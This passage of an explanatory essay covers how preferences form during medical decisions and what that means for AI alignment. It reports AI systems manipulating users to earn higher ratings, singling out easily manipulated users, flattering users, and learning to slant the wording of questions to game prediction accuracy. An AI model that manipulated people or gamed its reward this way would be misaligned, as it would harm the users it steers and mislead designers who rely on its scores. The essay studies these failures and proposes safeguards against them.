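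Researchers have tested decision aids much more thoroughly. A decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that explains the options and their likely outcomes and helps people work out which outcomes matter most to them. Dawn Stacey and colleagues (2024) reviewed 209 randomized trials with more than 107,000 participants for Cochrane, an organization that publishes reviews of medical evidence. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised knowledge test scores by about 12 points out of 100 and nearly doubled the share of people who judged the risks accurately. People who used them were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values.

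The gains in knowledge are easy to interpret, because the chance of surviving an operation doesn't depend on how anyone asks about it. The match between values and choices is harder to interpret. Researchers typically have people rate how much they care about something, such as avoiding surgery, and then check whether their choice fits the rating. If people form both the rating and the choice while using the aid, the two may agree for the same reason that Ariely's students gave consistent prices for a noise after hearing an arbitrary number.

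In a trial by Angelo Volandes and colleagues (2009), a video decision aid changed people's choices and made them more stable. The researchers described advanced dementia to 200 people aged 65 or older and asked what care they would want if they had it. About half also watched a two-minute video of a patient with the condition. Of those who heard only the description, 64% chose comfort care, compared with 86% of those who also saw the video. Six weeks later, 29% of the first group had changed their minds, compared with 6% of the second.

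One explanation is that the video gave people something closer to experience, which is one of Fischhoff's conditions for having a ready answer. But a film of a patient with dementia laughing with her grandchildren might have produced equally steady answers in favor of longer life. Since the makers of an aid choose what it shows, they help construct the preferences of everyone who uses it. That is a reason to test each aid against a rival aid made by people who favor the other option. If both lead to the same choices, the patients' preferences probably did not come from what the makers chose to show.

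### Asking before it is too late

In advance care planning, people discuss future treatment with clinicians and family while they still can, and often write down what they want. Funer and Hempeler, in *Artificial Intelligence and Delegated Decision-Making*, argue that predictions of what a patient would want should come second to this planning because they "reconstruct probabilities, not authorship". In their view, a surrogate's decision is legitimate mainly because it rests on a will that the patient reflected on and expressed herself. They would use AI to help people plan, for instance by structuring the conversations and making the results easier to record.

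This argument holds even though people often form preferences while planning, because a view someone formed that afternoon can still be her own. Prediction works only if a preference already exists, or at least if there is a definite answer to predict, and planning requires neither. In this respect, constructed preferences are a reason to favor planning, provided the conversation is good.

Trials show that advance care planning can work, though not always. Karen Detering and colleagues (2010) studied 309 hospital patients aged 80 or older in Melbourne, about half of whom received help with planning. Among those who died within six months, doctors and relatives knew and followed the wishes of 25 of the 29 patients in the planning group but only 8 of the 27 in the other group. A European trial by Ida Korfage and colleagues (2020), with 1,117 patients who had advanced cancer, found that planning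 did not improve quality of life. The Australian result is more relevant here because it measures whether care followed the patient's wishes, but it rests on 56 deaths. It also does not show how much the planning conversations shaped the wishes that doctors later followed.

Last month, Ines would have said yes or no depending on her doctor's words, so a form she signed after a planning conversation could have reflected the wording as much as her values. It would have been better for her doctor to give her both figures, ask for her reasons on each side, and return to the subject some weeks later. If her answer still changed, the form could say that.

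It could also say how much freedom her brother has. Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues (1992) asked 150 dialysis patients how strictly they wanted others to follow their directives if they developed advanced dementia. Of these patients, 39% wanted no leeway, 31% wanted their surrogates to have complete leeway, and the rest fell in between. A person who can't decide about ventilators may be able to decide whom she trusts to decide. Her answer could also vary with the wording, but permission for her brother to use his judgment would still come from her, unlike a forecast.

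### One fixed score for every option

AI systems run into the same difficulty when they learn what people want from what they choose. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a critique of how researchers try to make AI systems act on human values, describe the usual model. It assigns every option a score *U*, also called its utility or reward, and assumes that a person's chance of choosing option *c* is

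P(*c*) = exp(β*U*(*c*)) / (the sum of exp(β*U*) over all the options).

The number β measures how reliably the person picks high-scoring options. If β is zero, she chooses at random, and as β grows, she comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring option. A system observes choices, infers the scores that make those choices most likely, and then acts to achieve high scores. Companies that train chatbots do something similar when they ask people which of two replies is better, fit a scoring model to the comparisons, and train the chatbot to produce replies that score well.

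Suppose β is 1 and going without ventilation scores zero. If 80 of 100 patients like Ines agree when their doctors speak of survival, ventilation must score about 1.39, because exp(1.39) is 4 and 4/(4 + 1) is 80%. If 40 agree when their doctors speak of death, it must score about −0.41, so no fixed score fits both. A system that ignores the wording and receives an even mixture of the two will settle on a score of 0.41, which implies a 60% chance of yes, a mild preference for ventilation that these patients showed in neither conversation.

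The model also has trouble combining different kinds of evidence. Researchers have extended it from choices to direct comparisons, stated scores and even ordinary sentences, assuming that the same underlying scores produce them all. But most of Loomes and Pogrebna's participants chose the P bet and set a higher price on the $ bet. A system that learned from both the choices and the prices would have to treat at least one of them as noise, although each was fairly consistent.

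The formula also implies that adding an option never changes the odds between the options already there. If a shopper is equally likely to take a soft or a medium pillow, the two must remain equally likely after the shop adds a firm one. But Simonson's shopper, who likes whatever is in the middle, would now take the medium pillow more often than the soft one.

Designers could correct for known biases, as behavioral economists do when they purify preferences, but a system can't identify from choices alone which part of a person's behavior is bias. In the formula, multiplying every score and β by −1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a woman who reliably picks what she likes best produces the same data as one who reliably picks what she likes least. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) showed that preferring simpler explanations doesn't solve the general problem. Zhi-Xuan and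 colleagues suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and attention, so that a system gives more weight to decisions people have thought about longer. This rules out the woman who seeks what she dislikes, but it doesn't help with someone who would still answer either way after a week's thought.

They also propose replacing the fixed score with three stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values separately, then works out, where she can, how those values trade off in this situation, and finally decides. For Ines, ventilation is better for time with her family and worse for independence. The second stage produces no ranking, and the three-stage model can represent that. The usual model would have to treat her as finding the options equally good, which is different, as the quieter ventilator showed.

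The three-stage model describes more accurately how people construct preferences, but it is harder to learn from data. A system still needs a rule for what to do when there is no ranking. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think designers should base that rule on the standards we expect of a good assistant rather than on the person's preferences. Doctors already work under such standards. For example, they must tell a patient about the alternatives regardless of what they predict she will choose.

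### A system that scores better by changing the person

Fixed scores cause a worse problem when the system can influence the person whose preferences it is learning. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who uses a system that can show him conspiracy theories. At first he doesn't want to see them, and he scores the first one at −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each further one at +100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original state of mind.

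Suppose that showing Bob nothing scores zero. A system that shows him conspiracy theories at every one of *H* steps scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, for a total of 100(*H* − 2). That total is −100 with one step, zero with two and 800 with ten, so with ten steps the best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him that way. The system manipulates him, though no one programmed it to, because his scores count at the moment he gives them, as clicks do for many systems that recommend videos.

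The obvious remedy is to let a different version of Bob do the scoring. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules, and the table shows what the system would do under each if Bob starts in his original state.

| Whose scores count | What the system does to Bob |
|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | Makes him a conspiracy theorist if there are more than two steps |
| Bob as he is at the end | Makes him one even if there is only one step |
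| Bob as he was at the start | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | Leaves him alone |
| Bob at each step, but the system may not alter how his views develop | Leaves him alone |
| Bob as he is now, looking only one step ahead | Leaves him alone |
| One version of Bob, chosen by the designers | Depends on the version |
| Every version of Bob that could result, each of whom must find the system no worse than doing nothing | Leaves him alone |

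Most of the rules protect Bob but fail in other cases. If he had already been a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, the rule that uses his starting views would keep him one and push him back if he began to change his mind. A system that looks only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which people enjoy at the time but which later makes them distrust everything the system recommends. In another example, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. If the system judges outcomes by the preferences Derek had at the start, or by those he would have had without the system, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, miserable.

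Bob and Derek are invented, and Carroll and colleagues use them only to show that such failures are possible. Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and others (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, and some of the models learned to manipulate users to get good ratings. When only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, models learned to pick them out and behaved normally with the rest. In a milder case from real use, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update in April 2025 that had made it flatter its users, and explained that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Flattery doesn't necessarily change users, but ChatGPT won their approval in much the same way.

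The influence on Bob looks clearly wrong because most readers think conspiracy theories are bad for him, but the same figures would also fit a piano teacher whose pupil hates the first lesson and loves all the later ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the mathematics cannot always identify which influence is legitimate, so designers have to judge that themselves or accept a very cautious system.

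The most cautious rule in the table resembles Bernheim and Rangel's treatment of preferences, which credits a person only with rankings that hold across all reasonable situations. The rule works well for showing videos, because Bob loses little if the system does nothing. But it would forbid ventilating Ines, because she would judge ventilation worse than doing nothing if she had heard about death. Doing nothing means that she dies, which she would judge worse than ventilation if she had heard about survival. The rule always permits inaction, so it is a safeguard only where inaction is fairly harmless.

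### Questions from a machine

Bob's system acted on him without asking him anything. Other systems interview people to learn what they want, which raises the same problem as with Ines and her doctor. Belinda Li, Alex Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had language models question people about topics such as which articles they would like to read and when a moral rule should apply. The answers often predicted people's later judgments better than instructions the people had written themselves. Participants also reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. That is useful for helping people think, but it also means that the interview partly produced the preferences it was recording.

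Language models can also move opinions in a chosen direction. Jillian Fisher and colleagues (2025) had Americans discuss political topics with a model secretly given a liberal or conservative slant. Some topics were obscure, so many participants had no settled opinion beforehand. People tended to move toward the model's slant, sometimes against their own party's position. Samantha Chan and colleagues (2024) showed people a film of a robbery and then questioned them about it. When a chatbot asked some misleading questions and confirmed people's mistakes, they formed about three times as many false memories as people who were asked no misleading questions. Researchers set up the models in both studies to mislead, so the results show what a slanted questioner can do, not what ordinary chatbots usually do.

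But a system may learn to slant its questions without anyone intending it, much as Sharadin's video recommenders learn to steer people toward predictable tastes. Suppose a program asks patients like Ines about ventilation, predicts what each will decide, and receives a point for every correct prediction. If it describes the chance of survival and predicts yes, it is right 80% of the time. If it describes the chance of death and predicts no, it is right 60% of the time. Training will therefore favor the survival wording, and 80 patients in 100 will agree to ventilation, compared with 60 if each wording were used for half of them. Its designers would see accuracy rise and might conclude that the program understood its patients better.

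*Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people form preferences partly through their interactions with AI systems, so a test of whether a system satisfies the preferences people express can't distinguish a system that respects those preferences from one that has changed what people want. Such a test needs evidence from outside the conversation, such as what people later say to someone else, or what similar people say when they haven't talked to the system.

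Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest building systems that have no preference between contexts. Such a system would try to do well in whatever conversation it was having, but would gain nothing by steering people into one where its score is higher. The researchers admit it is unclear how to build this at scale. A simpler precaution is to reward the system for things like whether the patient can correctly explain her options afterward, and not for her answer or the accuracy of any prediction of it.

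A program that talks to thousands of people could also choose at random among several fair wordings to find out which decisions depend heavily on the wording, and for what kinds of patients. It could then tell the doctor which patients, like Ines, are likely to answer differently depending on the wording, so that he can give them both figures and more time, and ask them again before acting on their answer. One clear question may be enough for patients who would give the same answer to any wording.
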